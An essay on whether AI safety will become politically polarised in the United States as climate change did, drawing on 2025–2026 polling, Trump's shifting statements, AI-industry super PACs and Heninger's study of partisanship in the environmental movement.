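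The parties seem to have switched positions after Donald Trump returned to office. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies, according to an Axios Harris survey described in The Washington Times (2026). Democrats have since become more hostile and Republicans friendlier. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios, 2026).

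Republicans may be following Trump, or Democrats may be reacting against him. *Trump and AI* hints that the Democratic reaction matters more. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI and only 10% were unsure. Among Republicans, 40% approved and 42% were unsure, although 77% approved of his overall performance. While 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only 28% thought Trump did, so most of them had evidently not taken their priorities from him.

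### Who speaks for AI safety

The best-known scientific advocates of AI safety, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and neither has held political office. Company leaders also warn about the technology they sell, and in September 2026 some called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

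Navigator found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. Al Gore was far better known. Navigator also asked people whom they would trust to regulate AI, allowing up to three choices, and 48% chose independent experts while 21% chose AI companies.

Some of the nonprofits are easier to place politically. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has spent decades fighting corporations alongside Democrats. In November 2026 it and other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They cited company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If groups like Public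 Citizen become the main advocates for AI safety, it could become a Democratic issue through them, much as climate did through the environmental movement.

Politicians in both parties want limits on AI. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from that year's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also defended states' right to regulate AI. Among Democrats, Scott Wiener wrote California's law requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and Alex Bores sponsored a similar one in New York.

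The 99–1 vote, like the Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto, shows that senators agreed on what to reject, but it is little evidence of what they would pass. In the 99–1 vote, some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, some wanted to protect the powers of the states, and some feared catastrophe.

Democrats are divided too. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024. Nancy Pelosi had opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, had supported it. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But Thatcher also spoke up early on climate, and the issue did not become associated with her party.

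### Trump, from "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He had long used the same word for global warming. Rothschild describes him raging online that week against so-called doomers, while other Republicans took more nuanced positions.

Over the next two months, he softened his position on the danger. According to Navigator, he told a summit of technology executives that their companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". On 4 October he announced a task force on the subject. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements"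 of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

His position on policy hardly moved in those months, but he changed his position on whether there was a problem. AI safety could remain an ordinary dispute about regulation if Republican leaders accept that the danger is real and oppose only the remedy. But if they go back to calling it a "hoax", Republican voters will hear the kind of cue that preceded much of the fall in their belief in global warming.

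Navigator found that Republicans' net favourability towards AI rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October. But it had been +17 the previous December, so the September warnings may have caused only a temporary dip. Also, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the renaming order.

### "Doomers", effective altruists and "woke AI"

Some people in politics already treat concern about AI as the mark of a type of person. The broadest label, "doomer," suggests temperament more than party, and people on both sides use it. Two other labels have a clearer political slant.

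Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety, and two of the largest, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, also gave heavily to Democrats. Critics on the right therefore present AI safety as a project of liberal billionaires. Anthropic's founders had ties to the movement, and in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

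AI safety is not yet firmly seen as a left-wing issue, because much of the left dislikes the movement too, and prominent left-wing critics regard the issue as a billionaire's fantasy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction draws on an elitist ideology and distracts from the harm that AI companies do now.

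"Woke AI" refers to chatbots that seem to hold progressive views. In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only models that met its standard of neutrality. Some conservatives suspect that "safety" is a euphemism for this kind of political filtering. Researchers who worry about loss of control can fairly answer that whether a machine obeys an order to shut down has nothing to do with its opinions on gender. But companies often use the word "safety" for both, so people easily confuse them.

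All of this evidence is about politicians, donors and people who follow them online. If 83% of Americans have not heard of Amodei, presumably few know which movement his company's founders came from. Pollsters could find out whether the public links AI safety to one political camp by asking people to guess how someone who worries about AI votes, but none cited here has done that.

### Several issues under one name

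In a June 2026 comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post, Toby Tremlett said he thought that groups were forming along battle lines "but most of these groups are cross-party". His examples were opponents of data centres, techno-optimists and people worried about existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it). Different groups could end up championing different AI safety concerns.

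- **Loss of control.** This has no clear owner. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.
- **Jobs.** Both parties' voters want to protect workers, but Democrats feel more exposed. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Leaving out people without jobs, the figures are about 51% and 31%.
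- **Data centres.** In the same survey, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. Even among Republicans, only 28% were in favour.
- **Children.** Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn have made this one of their causes, often together with Democrats. It fits a conservative concern for the family, so it is probably the hardest to code as left-wing.
- **Bias.** The left worries about discrimination by race and sex, and the right about discrimination against conservatives. Each side has its own version of the problem.

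The data centres worry me most as a route to left-coding, because they connect AI with the environment, which Democrats already own. 

AP-NORC found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimise AI's environmental harm. Voters mostly treated climate as part of the environment. They may likewise not distinguish campaigns against data centres from campaigns against loss of control of AI if the two share platforms and slogans. The alliance would bring in more supporters, though, and rural Republicans who don't want a data centre next door are not obviously joining the left.

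### Organised opposition and the midterms

The AI industry organised against regulation much earlier in the public argument than the coal and oil companies did. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These committees, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, aimed to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

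But the industry was divided. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. By August, super PACs on both sides were spending on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The industry's groups also supported both Democrats and Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics when both parties' voters turned on them. Fossil fuel companies, by contrast, already leaned Republican in 1990.

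Most of the Republicans whom the AI industry's super PACs backed in the November elections lost, as did the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

That reading suits Public First, but Republicans did badly in general. Five weeks before the election, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead 51% to 39% in the race for the House, so many of these candidates would have lost whoever funded them. To show that AI money hurt them, someone would need to compare them with similar Republicans who didn't receive it.

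AI was also still a secondary issue. Navigator found that the share of Americans who placed it among the top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, compared with 61% for the cost of living. Quinnipiac found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but such a preference does not often decide a vote.

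### How the conditions compare with climate

| Condition | Climate | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An early partisan owner | Democrats, largely through environmental groups | None, or a weak Democratic lead |
| One dominant partisan figure | Gore, who demanded action | Trump, who opposes strong regulation |
| Costly remedies that one side dislikes | Energy taxes, emissions limits and a treaty | Few so far, but a slowdown or a treaty would qualify |
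| Organised opposition | Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies, from 1989 | AI companies and investors, with the industry divided |

Only the last condition is clearly present. The second is present in reverse. Conservatives who disliked Gore had a reason to reject the problem he described. With AI, the most partisan figure is telling people not to worry, which gives Democrats a reason to disagree with him. That could give Democrats ownership of AI safety even if they do little to earn it. Republicans would then have to choose between their own concern and their party's leader. On climate, most of them eventually moved towards their leaders.

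Whether the third condition holds depends on what safety advocates ask for. Tests before release would not hurt most voters in any way they would notice. A slowdown could reduce economic growth and, as many Republicans see it, make the United States lose the race with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. An international treaty to limit AI, for which Kyoto is an uncomfortable precedent, would therefore start with a partisan gap that safety testing does not have.

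### Is a committed party worth having?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the environmental movement for AI Impacts, thinks partisanship did it more harm than good. A movement might welcome partisanship if it brought a party that would fight for its cause. In *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (Heninger, 2024), he looks for benefits in three places.

The first is public support. In 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next twenty years, support fell sharply among Republicans and stayed about level among Democrats, so overall support declined. In answers to Gallup's questions on global warming, support was roughly flat between 2001 and 2021.

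Heninger then counted major environmental laws since 1945, using official lists plus the amendments Wikipedia treats as major. Congress passed far more between the 1960s and the 1980s than before or since. Treaties follow the same pattern. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s but never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

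His last test is what presidents do with their own powers. Clinton's administration negotiated the Kyoto treaty, and Bush's refused to implement it. Obama joined the Paris agreement, Trump left it and Biden rejoined. AI policy has already been reversed like this once. Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government in 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

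The count of laws is the weakest part of the argument. A country needs to create its basic environmental laws only once, so the number of new ones should fall even if nobody becomes partisan. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Karol found that party became more important to environmental votes from the late 1970s, when Congress was still passing major laws. A reader, Michael Goff, commented that opponents may have just learned how to resist, and that polarisation was largely inevitable given the Republicans' ties to business. If so, environmentalists could not have kept the support of both parties.

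The main evidence that a cause benefits from having one committed party is the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that Democrats passed in 2022 without a single Republican vote. Goff sees it as the culmination of climate's rise to the centre of Democratic politics. When both parties support a cause only mildly, they can put it off for decades in favour of issues they care about more, and Egan's research suggests that parties prioritise their own issues when in power. But Republicans repealed much of the law's support for clean energy in 2025, which is the instability that Heninger describes.

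Whether one party's support is enough for AI safety depends partly on how long the protections have to last. A party with a narrow majority can require safety tests, and if the most dangerous period is short, a law that survives for one or two presidential terms might be enough. A treaty with China would need two-thirds of the Senate and successive presidents willing to keep it, and no single party is likely to provide both.
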